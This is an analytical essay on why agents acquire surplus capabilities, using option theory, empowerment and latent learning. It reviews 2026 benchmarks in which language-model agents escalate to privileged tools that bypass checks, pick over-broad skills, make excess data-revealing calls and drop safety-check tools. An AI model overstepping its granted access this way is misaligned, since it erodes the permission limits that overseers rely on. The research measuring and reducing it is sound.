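The effect on the capability's own value is easiest to see when using it has a cost. Suppose driving off-road costs the courier 3 in fuel. If every trip on the road had a delay costing 2, the courier would never go off-road and the equipment would be worthless. If instead one trip in five had a delay costing 10 and the others had none, delays would still cost an average of 2 per trip. But the equipment would now save 7 on one trip in five, or 14 over ten periods, which is more than its price of 12. Pindyck makes the same point about factories. A firm that can stop production whenever the price falls below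 its running costs owns a series of options, one for each date at which it could produce.

Waiting becomes more valuable only if the agent will learn something in time to use it. A courier that already knows the odds will learn nothing useful by waiting, so it has no reason to delay. In the survey example, most of the important uncertainty disappears after one period, so the courier does better to wait unless it can get a large enough refund.

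An agent can also respond to uncertainty by acquiring a cheap right to act later and postponing the expensive investment. Pindyck's example is the oil industry in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but became harder to predict. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and other land containing oil, but they spent less on developing it and produced less. Whether uncertainty seemed to make the companies acquire more or less therefore depended on whether one looked at leases or oil wells. An AI agent that asked for many permissions that were easy to get but put off an expensive training run would be doing something similar.

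### When declining is the irreversible choice

So far the courier could always buy the capability later. Environmental economists studied a problem in which giving something up was irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of natural land, and Claude Henry published an article on the same effect of irreversibility that year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model.

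A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Land developed in the first period stays developed. The planner learns the true second-period benefits, which depend on an unknown factor θ, at the start of that period. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the benefits in the two periods, with 1 standing for developed land and 0 for preserved land. The expected values of the two initial choices are

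V(develop) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

V(preserve) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

The maximum appears only in the second line because only the planner who preserves the land can still choose. A planner who forgets about the coming information would instead work out the average benefit of each second-period use and take the larger average. The option value is the amount by which this mistake undervalues preservation:

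E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

It can never be negative, because someone who chooses after learning θ can always make the choice they would have made without learning it.

Suppose that developing land now yields 3 in the first period and 12 in the second, for a total of 15. Preserving it yields nothing in the first period and, if it stays preserved, either 0 or 20 in the second, with equal probability. A planner who uses averages expects preserved land to yield 10 in the second period. Developing it then would yield 12, so the planner values preservation at 12 and develops immediately. A planner who expects to learn the preserved land's value before the second period will develop it then if that value is 0 and keep it otherwise, which is worth 16 on average. This is more than the 15 from developing now, so preservation is better. The option value is 4, the difference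 between 16 and 12.

Fisher shows that, in a two-period model, this option value is equivalent to the one in Dixit and Pindyck's theory. Waiting to invest is valuable only because the firm will learn something while it can still decide whether to invest. Both theories favour the action that keeps the choice open. For Pindyck's firm this means not building the factory, and for the planner it means not giving up the land.

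If an agent won't get another chance to acquire a capability, acquiring it now can keep the choice open. Suppose the seller offers the courier the off-road equipment today only, for 24, with a refund of 14 if the courier returns it after the survey. The equipment would save an average of 20 in late fees, so a courier that ignored the survey would refuse. But a courier that plans to return the equipment if the road is safe expects to pay only 24 − 0.5 × 14 = 17, which is less than 20, so it should buy. For an AI agent, the last chance might come just before a registration period closes or an administrator leaves. Pindyck notes that firms may also have to invest quickly to get ahead of competitors. Omohundro similarly argues that AI systems would acquire resources early to keep rivals from taking them.

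These results are simplest when the agent must take all of something or none of it. When it can choose how much to take, keeping options open may not be best. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than people generally recognise, but it fails for decision makers who are very unwilling to give up benefit in one period for more in another.

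### Combining the two cases

Most acquisitions are partly reversible, and many can be made later at a different price. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) treats both possibilities as options and finds that being able to expand later generally reduces a firm's incentive to invest now, while being able to disinvest later increases it.

The courier example shows how the two options combine. Let *R* be the refund on a safe road, as before, and let *P* be the price of the equipment after the survey. Buying now for 12 has an expected cost of 12 − 0.5*R*. Waiting has an expected cost of 2 + 0.5*P*, as long as *P* is no more than 36, the late fees that the equipment would then prevent. Buying now is better when

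R + P > 20.

If the price stays at 12, the courier should buy now only if the refund is more than 8, as before. If there is no refund, it should buy now only if the later price will be above 20. A refund of 5 and a later price of 16 would together justify buying now, although neither would alone.

Reversibility explains why the same kind of agent might acquire some capabilities early and others late. An AI agent can usually give up a software permission without loss but may have to wait days to get it back, so it has a reason to ask early. Fine-tuning a model on a specialised task uses computing time that can't be recovered, and the same training will probably be available next month, perhaps more cheaply, so the agent has a reason to wait.

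### Why agents keep capabilities after the need has passed

Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. Pindyck gives the example of foreign firms that began selling in the United States when the dollar was strong and continued after it weakened. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) explains such behaviour with a model of a firm that must pay to enter or leave a market, where the price of its product changes at random.

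The firm's best policy is to enter if the price rises above an upper trigger and leave if it falls below a lower one. Suppose it costs 10 a year to produce one unit, 20 to enter and 4 to leave, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A firm that expected today's price to last for ever would enter at 11, which covers production and the interest on the entry cost. It would leave at 9.8, because by staying it earns 0.2 a year in interest on the exit cost. Dixit shows that under uncertainty, the upper trigger is higher than 11 and the lower trigger is below 9.8. An active firm accepts some losses because if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay the entry cost again to return.

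Between the entry and exit triggers, a firm already in the market stays in and a firm outside it stays out. The two firms can have the same costs, beliefs and goals, so that only their histories explain the difference. Dixit's numerical results show substantial hysteresis even when entry and exit costs are small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses the theory to explain why firms stay in business through long periods of losses.

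The courier example shows a simpler version of this gap, even without future uncertainty. For a ten-period contract with upkeep of 0.5 per period, the courier should buy the equipment if the probability of a blockage is above 0.17. A courier that already owns it should keep it if the probability is above 0.05, because it only has to pay for upkeep. If someone offers the owner a one-time payment of 8 for the equipment, the threshold for keeping it rises to 0.13. At an offer of 12, it rises to 0.17, the same as the threshold for buying.

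The courier keeps the equipment because replacing it would be expensive, not because of the money already spent on it, which would be the sunk-cost fallacy. The owner's threshold is 0.05 whether the equipment cost 12, cost 100 or was a gift. The original price matters only if it indicates the replacement cost. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by varying the price agents originally paid while holding the replacement cost fixed, and then doing the reverse.

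Hysteresis is also not universal. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a research project with an unpredictable outcome. As in Dixit's model, the firm demands a high expected return before starting, but it may then abandon the project sooner than a firm that ignored the value of waiting, sometimes while the expected profit is still positive.

People sometimes give up more to keep an option than the option is worth. In experiments published in 2004, Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely asked participants to play a computer game with several doors, each leading to a room. Participants had a limited number of clicks. Clicking inside a room earned money, while changing rooms used up clicks that could have earned more. In some versions, doors that a participant had not visited recently shrank and then disappeared. Participants spent more effort and money on keeping these doors available, even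 when the rooms behind them seemed to be of little interest. The tendency persisted when they had more information, more experience or clearer warnings about the cost. The final experiment suggested that participants disliked losing options more than they valued flexibility.

A rational agent would keep a door open only if it might want to go through it later. The experiments therefore provide a third explanation for keeping capabilities, besides replacement costs and sunk costs. They involved people, so they do not show that AI agents trained on human writing have the same tendency, but they suggest checking whether an agent whose permissions expire when unused makes pointless requests to keep them active.

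### Whether skill libraries only grow

Some AI agents write procedures or tools while they work and store them in a skill library for later tasks. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of security risks, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) claim that such libraries grow but rarely lose anything. They call this capability monotonicity and argue that "evolution almost never selects for capability reduction". Once a tool has proved useful, later versions of the agent inherit it, even if it is dangerous.

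The theory of hysteresis gives some support to this claim. Deleting a script doesn't recover the effort of making it, and keeping one more file takes almost no resources, so even a small chance of needing the script again is a reason to keep it. But the survey treats growth as a defining property of these systems, and its model partly assumes the result, because none of its four operations (creating, selecting, refining and reusing tools) deletes anything. Lin and colleagues also argue that agents tend to discard tools that perform safety checks, because these slow the agent down. If so, the libraries do lose tools, and the concern is which tools they lose.

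*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that a library need not keep growing. Its system, SpeedRunner, alternates between performing tasks and revising its library. In the revision stage, a coding agent examines records of earlier attempts and can add, edit or delete functions. The experiment compared SpeedRunner with Agent Skill Induction (ASI), an earlier method that only adds functions, and with a method that stores written advice instead of code. All three used the language model GPT-5.4-mini.

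The most relevant test took place in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary school science. The agents practised electricity tasks for 200 attempts, then switched to classification tasks, keeping their libraries. The two kinds of task had little in common, so the agents no longer needed most of their electricity skills. At the end, SpeedRunner had about 40 functions and ASI had about 160. The researchers then tested the agents on the electricity tasks again.

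| Method | Change in success on the old tasks | Change in cost on the old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SpeedRunner (revises its library) | −3.3 percentage points | −27.1% |
| ASI (only adds functions) | +4.4 percentage points | +40.6% |
| Written advice | −5.6 percentage points | +6.8% |

Storing ASI's larger library took few resources, but keeping it made the model produce more text per attempt, because the model's prompt described many functions.

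The differences in success are too small to show much about forgetting. Each test used 30 tasks, and the researchers ran every method three times, so a change of 3.3 percentage points is three attempts out of 90, and ASI's gain is four. The changes in cost are much larger, but deletion may not be their main cause. ASI normally checks each new function by repeating the task that produced it, but the researchers removed this check because their experiment did not allow agents to repeat tasks. SpeedRunner also had a different prompt and could use code to analyse its past attempts. When the researchers removed its features one at a time in another environment, removing the ability to run code raised its costs the most.

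A small library of functions can provide as much ability as a large one. SpeedRunner wrote general functions that handled a whole task, while ASI tended to store fixed sequences of actions from particular attempts. In Crafter, a survival game, a third system, Voyager, repeatedly wrote the same combat instructions into new functions, while SpeedRunner revised the functions it already had. These results contradict the claim that the number of tools must keep growing, but not the claim that agents seldom lose abilities, since SpeedRunner had fewer functions but performed almost as well on its old tasks.

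Growth also has a practical limit. In Crafter, the ASI and Voyager libraries became too large for the model to read at once, after which the revision stage made no further changes.

### When an AI agent should drop a skill

Deciding whether to keep a skill is like the courier's decision about maintaining its equipment. Suppose that describing a skill in the prompt adds 200 tokens to every task and that writing it again would take 20,000. The agent should keep the skill if it expects to use it at least once in every 100 tasks. If it can restore the skill from a saved copy using 2,000 tokens, it should keep the skill in the prompt only if it expects to use it at least once in every 10 tasks. The agent therefore has more reason to delete skills when deletion is easier to reverse.

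SpeedRunner stores earlier versions of its library, so in principle it can recover a function it has deleted. Instead of deleting a function, it can also mark it as private, which hides it from the model performing the task but lets other functions use it. Huang and colleagues found that making all functions visible raised costs and reduced performance. The agent can thus avoid much of the upkeep without giving up the capability, though a hidden function that contains a flaw may still cause harm in later tasks.

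Permissions are different because the agent can't restore them itself. Slow approvals give it a reason to keep permissions as well as to ask for them early. An organisation that wants its agents to hold fewer permissions could therefore speed up approvals as well as remove unused permissions. Faster approvals would not help with the inactive agents in Arrakis Security's data, which kept their credentials because nobody was responsible for removing them.

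## How surplus capabilities arise without being planned

An agent may have capabilities its goal doesn't require without ever having considered how likely it was to need them. This can result from neglect, as with Arrakis Security's inactive agents, or from error, as with the planners that built useless tools. Surplus can also arise without either, because an agent's reward may favour control for its own sake or a useful capability may come with others. Learning can give an agent information its goal doesn't require, and a system built for one job may be able to do others because of how its parts fit together.

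### Agents rewarded for control

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. It is the channel capacity between the agent's actions and later states, which means the largest amount of information that the agent could send, through its actions, to someone who sees only the later state. In a given starting state,

E = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)],

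where *A* is the action or sequence of actions, *S′* is the later state, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing *A* at random. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning which action the agent took, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities.

Suppose the courier can drive from its depot to any of four towns and always reaches the one it chooses. If it chooses each town with equal probability, H(S′) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The other term is zero because the action determines the destination, so the courier's empowerment is 2 bits. If off-road equipment lets it reach four more towns, its empowerment rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

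Noise lowers these figures. Suppose some trips end in the wrong town, with all the wrong towns equally likely.

| Trips that end in the wrong town | Empowerment with four towns | Empowerment with eight towns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 1.37 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 1 in 4 | 0.79 bits | 1.49 bits |

Four towns that the courier can reach reliably therefore give it more empowerment than eight towns that it misses a quarter of the time.

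This formula, unlike the one for POWER, contains no goals, so the courier gains one bit of empowerment from access to four more towns even if it has no customers there and the road is never blocked. For an agent whose only reward is empowerment, the extra access isn't surplus, because the agent is rewarded for having more control. The access becomes surplus when the agent also has a task that doesn't need it, for instance when developers add empowerment to a task reward to encourage exploration.

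Researchers had long predicted that agents rewarded in this way would gather resources, but had shown it only in simple environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction in larger ones, where calculating empowerment exactly is impractical. The paper instead estimates empowerment from skills, which are ways of behaving that the agent labels with random vectors. A classifier receives the state in which a skill began and a later state, and predicts which skill the agent was following. If its predictions are accurate, the skills lead to distinguishable results, so the agent had a lot of control in the starting state.

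The method, called SEE, trains two policies. One carries out the skills. The other receives the empowerment estimate as its reward and learns to reach states from which many distinguishable skills are possible. In each episode, the empowerment-seeking policy acts for 100 steps, and then the agent draws a skill at random and follows it.

Ji and colleagues used three simulators, one of them in two versions. In Ant, a four-legged robot shares an arena with a ball, and empowerment is measured over everything in the scene. AntSoccer uses the same arena but measures empowerment only over the ball's position. BuilderBench has a gripper and three blocks. Craftax-Classic, a version of the survival game Crafter, has 17 possible actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. They compared SEE with two earlier empowerment methods, VIM and LatentGCE, in every setting except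 Craftax-Classic.

| Setting | What the agent's empowerment covered | What the agent did first | What the earlier methods did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 features of the scene | Walked to the centre of the arena | Barely moved |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Walked to the ball | Did not reliably get close to it |
| BuilderBench | The positions of three blocks | Moved behind the blocks and stayed there | Disturbed the blocks but did not stay close |
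| Craftax-Classic | 12 features of its inventory | Gathered materials and made tools | No comparison |

In Craftax-Classic the agent unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode, although its reward did not include them. Other researchers' best reported figure for agents without an external reward was about 5.5 after the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it also built shelters out of plants and tables when enemies appeared at night. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

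The result about resources is less surprising given that empowerment in this game covered only the inventory. An agent rewarded for being able to change its inventory in many ways has a direct reason to collect materials. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over them would include the ability to make the agent's own health worse. Such choices also changed behaviour in Ant and AntSoccer, where the same robot in the same kind of arena went to the centre when everything counted and to the ball when only the ball did. Predicting whether an empowerment-seeking agent will gather a resource therefore requires knowing what its designers count as control.

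One variant of the method unlocked more than nine achievements, but its estimates were no longer a lower bound on empowerment. Another scored well on achievements while its estimated empowerment collapsed. Some of the progress in the game may therefore come from exploration that the training encouraged, rather than from the pursuit of control.

The empowerment-seeking policy acts before the agent draws a skill, much as the diner in Ahn and Sarver's example picks a restaurant before she knows what she will want to eat. In that respect, the agent resembles one preparing for uncertainty. But the draw gives every skill the same chance, whether or not anyone will ever need that skill, and evidence about future tasks would not change those chances, so the draw is not a forecast.

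### Capabilities that come in bundles

An agent may also acquire a capability because it comes with something else the agent wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes robots whose reward depends on how much power people have, and these robots aren't trying to increase their own control. A person's power is roughly the number of different goals they could reliably achieve. If someone can bring about any one of *k* outcomes with certainty, the paper's measure of their power is log₂ *k*, the same as empowerment.

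In an example called "inadvertent power seeking", a robot faces a row of closed boxes. Each box contains switches that each control a separate aspect of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in a box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes, operate switches and hand them to the person, but it cannot talk. The person can operate only the switches that the robot has handed over.

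The robot's best plan is to open a box, hand over the readable switches immediately and go on to the next box. It keeps the other switches because handing them over would take time and the person could not use them. If each box holds ten two-setting switches, three of them readable, then after five boxes the person has 15 switches, or 15 bits of control, and the robot has 35.

The robot does not use its 35 switches because it doesn't know how the person would want them set, and operating them would delay the next box. They fit the definition of surplus, but the robot did not take them for possible later use. If carrying them slowed the robot down even slightly and dropping them took no time, it would drop them.

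Heitzig and Potham then change one rule, so that each box opens only after the robot has flipped all the switches it kept from the previous box. The robot now flips them, because each new box gives the person three more switches. To open five boxes, it changes 28 aspects of the world without knowing whether anyone wants the changes. The robot's goal is the same as before, but a small change in circumstances has led it to use capabilities it had left unused.

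In another variation, some switches would destroy the world, and the robot sometimes makes mistakes. If these switches become more common with each box, opening another box eventually risks more human power than it adds, and the best plan is to stop. A robot that makes more mistakes should stop sooner, but is also more likely to open another box by accident.

Heitzig and Potham did not test this argument, which is about an invented case. In their one simulation, a robot in a small grid fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs. The robot needed the key, so the simulation could not show whether it would keep things it had no use for. They suggest research as a more realistic case of bundling. An AI system that does research for people and reports everything it finds may still gain more from the work than those people do, if it can understand some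 findings that they cannot.

The coding assistant in TechRadar's account got its extra passwords in a similar way, because they were in the same file as the token. Splitting the file would have prevented this without changing the assistant. But bundling does not explain every excessive acquisition. When an agent makes an over-privileged tool choice, for example, a weaker tool that would suffice is available separately.

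### Learning more than the goal uses

Information is a capability too, and an agent can pick it up without looking for it. Psychologists call this latent learning. Blodgett introduced the idea in 1929 and Tolman developed it in the 1940s, both from experiments with rats in mazes. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main finding, which is that rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed while exploring a maze, but still learned where both were. When experimenters put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats went quickly to the right places.

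The rats did not need to forecast their own hunger to learn this. Remembering some of what it passes may be enough for an animal. Natural selection could have favoured such a memory because animals' needs change. If so, the preparation happened over many generations, not in the individual rat. Later research links some latent learning to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering particular events, though damage to it impairs latent learning in only some experiments.

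Lampinen and colleagues asked whether machine-learning systems can do the same. In one test, they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 4,096 codebooks. Each codebook gave a substitute for each of 40 symbols. The training data contained definitions of the codebooks and exercises in using them to encode messages. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain symbols out of the exercises but kept them in the definitions. The trained model could recite the definitions, and it could encode messages with the omitted symbols when given the definition. Without the definition, it scored close to zero on those symbols.

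A second test used facts the model had seen in only one direction. A model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" should be able to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" The researchers trained a model on 20,000 made-up facts and on the reversed forms of all but 200 of them. It again scored close to zero on the missing reversals, although it could reverse a fact it had just read.

Training rewarded the models for predicting or reconstructing everything they saw, so they had not ignored the unused information, but they lacked a way to apply it to a new task. Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave some models a simple form of memory. Before each task, these models received at least one relevant record from their training, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. With this help they did very well on both tests, but only if they had also practised using information from one part of a document to answer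 questions in another part. Without that practice, they scored only about 12 per cent on the reversals and 6 per cent on the codebooks.

The researchers also built a version of the rats' task in which agents learned to find objects in simulated mazes, each containing 20 objects. During training, 15 of the objects were used as targets, and the agents passed the other five many times without being asked to find them. When the researchers later made one of those five the target, agents with records of earlier episodes found it significantly more often than agents without them, but still did much worse than on the objects they had practised finding. The agents without records sometimes succeeded too, because they could come across an object by exploring.

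These experiments used oracle retrieval, in which the system always receives a relevant record. A real agent has to find the right record itself, so the results show what retrieval could achieve rather than what existing memory systems achieve. The models were also trained from scratch on narrow data. In another test, models without retrieval did fairly well when the training data contained strong associations that hinted at the answer.

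The results limit Richens and colleagues' point that a world model can serve new tasks. The maze agents were competent at reaching 15 objects and had seen the other five, but their stored information did not make them competent at reaching those. If an AI agent keeps complete records of its work, a better search tool could therefore turn them into new abilities, even if the agent acquires nothing else.

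### By-products of how a system is built

A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that turns food into energy and the molecules the cell needs to grow. Barve and Wagner reported in 2013 that networks selected to live on one food source could often live on others. *Phenotypic constraints promote latent versatility and carbon efficiency in metabolic networks* (2014) describes this as a latent capacity to grow in other environments.

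A cell can gain a surplus ability from reactions it already uses. Suppose a cell needs substance D and makes it from food A in three steps: A to B, B to C and C to D. If the cell can absorb B or C from its surroundings, it can also live on either, although it has only ever eaten A. Deleting reactions to remove this surplus ability would also leave the cell unable to live on A, because it uses every reaction in the chain for that diet.

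A species that can digest an unfamiliar food may have inherited the ability from ancestors that ate it, so evidence from living cells alone could not establish this explanation. Computer models avoid this problem by generating networks that have no ancestors. *Genotype networks, innovation, and robustness in sulfur metabolism* (2010) required random networks to be viable on a given number of sulfur sources and found that they were generally viable on more. Each reported average covers 200 networks, 20 for each of ten sets of required sources. The procedure did not favour the additional sources, so the structure of the networks must account for their ability to use these sources. The 2014 study varied the number of environments in which a network had to survive, and concluded that such requirements promote this latent versatility.

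Biologists call a trait an exaptation when it serves a purpose other than the one it evolved for. *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism* (Hosseini and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of feathers, which provided insulation or waterproofing before birds used them to fly. Hosseini and Wagner point out that individual examples cannot show how often useful traits begin as by-products. Finding that out requires studying what a whole system could do, as the network models try to.

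Changing environments offer a competing explanation for the same versatility. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* examined 538 pairs of reactions that benefit a metabolic network in at least one environment only when it has both. The researchers added the reactions one at a time and tested the network in 321 new environments. For 40 per cent of the pairs, one reaction was enough for growth in at least one of these environments. A population whose environment kept changing could therefore acquire the first reaction for one food and the second for another, becoming versatile without any planning.

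AI agents can acquire surplus capabilities as by-products for similar reasons. An agent that learns to write programs for one job can write many other programs, and there may be no way to remove the unwanted ability without harming the wanted one.

### Telling these explanations apart from precaution

An unused capability looks the same whatever its origin, so an experimenter has to change the circumstances and see whether the agent still acquires it.

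| Why the agent has the capability | A change that should remove the surplus |
|---|---|
| Precaution | Make the feared event harmless |
| Reward for control | Stop rewarding control over the outcomes it affects |
| Bundling | Offer each part separately |
| Latent learning | Keep the unused information out of the agent's sight |
| By-product of structure | Build the system in a way that serves only one use |

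An agent rewarded for control may acquire more capabilities as its environment becomes less predictable, so this pattern is weaker evidence of precaution than it seems. Suppose the courier chooses among four towns, but a blockage keeps it at the depot on one trip in five. Its empowerment is then 1.6 bits, and off-road equipment would raise it to 2, a gain of 0.4 bits. If blockages affect two trips in five, the gain is 0.8 bits. A courier rewarded for empowerment would therefore value the equipment more as the risk rose, just as a cautious one would.

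The two couriers respond differently to the size of the late fee. If customers waive it, the cautious courier, which cares only about its costs, has no reason to buy the equipment, however often the road is blocked. The courier rewarded for empowerment still gains the same 0.4 or 0.8 bits. Doubling the fee makes the cautious courier willing to pay more for the equipment but does not change how much the other values it.

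A cautious agent may also not acquire more capabilities when uncertainty rises, because it may do better to wait, as in the survey example. To detect precaution, an experimenter should therefore tell the agent the odds, so that it learns nothing by waiting, and vary only the odds or the size of the loss.

Raising the price of capabilities helps to distinguish those an agent buys from those it acquires by accident. A cautious agent buys less as the price goes up, while the number of facts that an agent happens to remember, or of foods that a cell happens to be able to digest, does not depend on any price. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a draft research agenda with no results yet, proposes a test of this kind. Its agents could spend part of a budget on better sensors, more possible actions or better communication. Csaky predicts that they will do so only when it improves their long-run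 return. Agents that always invested too much regardless of price, or never invested despite clear gains, would count against the prediction. But a response to price would not by itself show that an agent was buying as a precaution. Csaky's agents are rewarded for learning to predict their observations better, and they too would buy less if sensors became more expensive. So would an agent rewarded for control, provided that its reward included the price.

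An experiment can test whether bundling explains a surplus by varying how much time the extra items add. If the robot could take three switches from a box and leave the other seven behind without losing time, it would have no reason to take all ten. If it still spent extra time taking all ten, its behavior would need another explanation.

A test of latent learning needs to let the agent choose where to look. An experimenter could put some objects along the agent's usual route and others down a side passage, then make it more likely that the agent will later have to find the ones in the side passage. An agent that learns only from what it passes would keep to its route, while one that prepares for a new task would make the detour if it were short enough to be worthwhile.

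To establish a baseline for by-products, experimenters could train many agents on a single task in a completely predictable environment, as the biologists generated many random networks with a single requirement, and record what else the agents can do. They could then train a second set on the same task in an environment that sometimes changes. If an ability is equally common in both sets, uncertainty isn't needed to explain it. If it is more common in the second set, that would show that variable conditions had encouraged it, but experimenters would still need the late-fee test to find out whether the agents acquire it as a precaution.

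## Whether current AI agents take more capability than their tasks need

To tell whether an agent has taken too much, an experimenter must know how much the task needs. In several studies from 2026, researchers worked out a small set of tools, permissions or data that would be enough for each task, then gave the tasks to language models that can call tools and recorded how often the models went beyond that set. Most models did so often, but each study defines excess differently, so the rates are not directly comparable.

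### Escalation when weaker tools fail

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* tests agents on 544 simulated tasks. In each task, the agent can choose from three standard tools and three more privileged ones, any of which could do the job. For example, an agent asked to enrol a student in a biology course can submit the request through the advising system or use an administrator's tool that skips the usual checks. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is briefly unavailable, and later calls succeed. The privileged tools always work the first time. The researchers count the agent's choice as over-privileged if it uses a privileged tool before trying every standard tool.

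Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, had the highest rates, at 64.9 and 55.9 per cent. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10 per cent. Most models were more likely to use administrator-level authority or bypass a check than to use a tool that affected more users or systems than necessary. Qwen3-8B, for instance, made an over-privileged choice in 87 per cent of the tasks where the stronger tools bypassed checks, but in 37 per cent of those where they had a wider reach.

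GPT-5.2 started with a privileged tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks. It used one in 13 more tasks after trying one standard tool, and in another 35 after trying two, for an overall rate of 9.7 per cent. It made its first choice before any tool had failed, and its instructions told it to stop once the job was done. If the standard tools had worked at once, GPT-5.2 would therefore probably have used a privileged tool in about 0.9 per cent of tasks. By this estimate, unreliable tools raised its rate roughly tenfold. The researchers report similar patterns for several other models and suggest that repeated failures make agents less confident that the standard tools can do the job.

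Such doubt justifies escalation only if the agent also thinks that using the stronger tool does little harm. Suppose each call takes one minute, and using the privileged tool also causes expected harm worth *h* minutes. Let *q* be the probability that a weaker tool will fail again. Escalating at once costs 1 + *h*. Trying a weaker tool first, and escalating only if it fails, costs 1 + *q*(1 + *h*) on average, so it is the better choice when

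q < h / (1 + h).

If *h* is 9, the agent should try a weaker tool unless it is more than 90 per cent sure it will fail. If *h* is zero, the agent should escalate whenever there is any chance of another failure. The instructions told agents that they could retry or switch tools but did not mention privilege, so each agent had to decide how much the extra authority mattered.

Adding a security principle that told agents to prefer tools with few privileges and to retry at the same level before escalating helped somewhat, but less once standard tools had started to fail. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After this training, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4 to 10.5 per cent, but its over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. In a second model, harmful behaviour also fell sharply, but over-privileged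 choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

The researchers had more success with training that directly targeted privileged tool use. They first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for finishing with standard tools alone and −1 for using a privileged tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and its general abilities changed little. However, in both the training simulator and the test, a standard tool always works on the second call. The models may have learned that retrying works, which would not help them with a permanently broken tool.

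### Skills broader than the request

Many agents work from skills, which are written instructions for one kind of task, including what the agent may and may not do. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models choose narrow skills and stay within them. They wrote 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management, and assigned each to one of five privilege levels, which they did not show the models.

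In the first test, the model reads short descriptions of 20 skills and picks one for each of 600 requests. To check how many emails are unread, for example, it could pick a skill that gives access only to folder names and counts, or one that can also send and delete messages in bulk. In the second test, which has 1,543 requests, the researchers assign the skill and show the model its full instructions, along with a list of every tool in that area, including tools that go beyond the skill. The model must then write out the calls it would make.

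In the first test, the models picked a skill with more privilege than necessary for between 30.5 per cent (GPT-5.5) and 52.7 per cent (GPT-5.4) of requests. In the second, they went beyond the minimal set of tools for between 43.8 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 61.2 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash). Li and colleagues mainly report a "fail rate", which also counts empty or unreadable answers. Such answers account for about 21 points of GPT-5.5's 51.2 per cent fail rate in the first test.

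The wording of the request and the design of the tools greatly affected the fail rates. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the ten models.

| Test | Kind of request | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill | Makes the required authority fairly explicit | 3–17% |
| | Suggests complete control | 18–41% |
| | Uses a verb with several meanings | 33–62% |
| | Suggests a wider scope than necessary | 75–87% |
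| Choosing tools | Has a straightforward minimal answer | 5–51% |
| | Mentions several targets | 12–68% |
| | Falls near the limit of the assigned skill | 71–96% |
| | Is easier to meet with a broader tool | 75–98% |

Some of the excess in the second test may be harmless, because the test counts any tool outside the reference answer as excess, even one with no more privilege than the tools in it. No model matched the reference answer for more than 2.2 per cent of online shopping requests, whereas the models matched it for 30 to 55 per cent of email requests. Such low shopping scores across all models may mean that the documentation did not give enough information to identify the expected answer. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 reference answers across both tests and initially agreed on 96.5 per cent of them, but they had helped to design the benchmark.

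Li and colleagues also deliberately did not tell the models to prefer narrow skills, because they wanted to see what models would do with ordinary documentation. Larger models were not consistently more restrained, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini in every setting. Models often exceeded a skill's limits even when shown those limits, so the researchers recommend that developers enforce permissions outside the model.

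### Calls and data beyond the request

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) counts extra tool calls instead of extra privileges. Its tasks cover eight areas in which tools can reveal private information, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. Checking a balance takes one call, but an agent may also look up recent transactions, savings and card details. The paper defines the minimal set strictly, as the fewest tools that would satisfy the literal words of the request.

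All seven models made more calls than necessary, with an average excess of about 0.7 calls per task. The number of calls ranged from 1.18 times the minimum for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the necessary tools than any other model, which makes its low figure less impressive.

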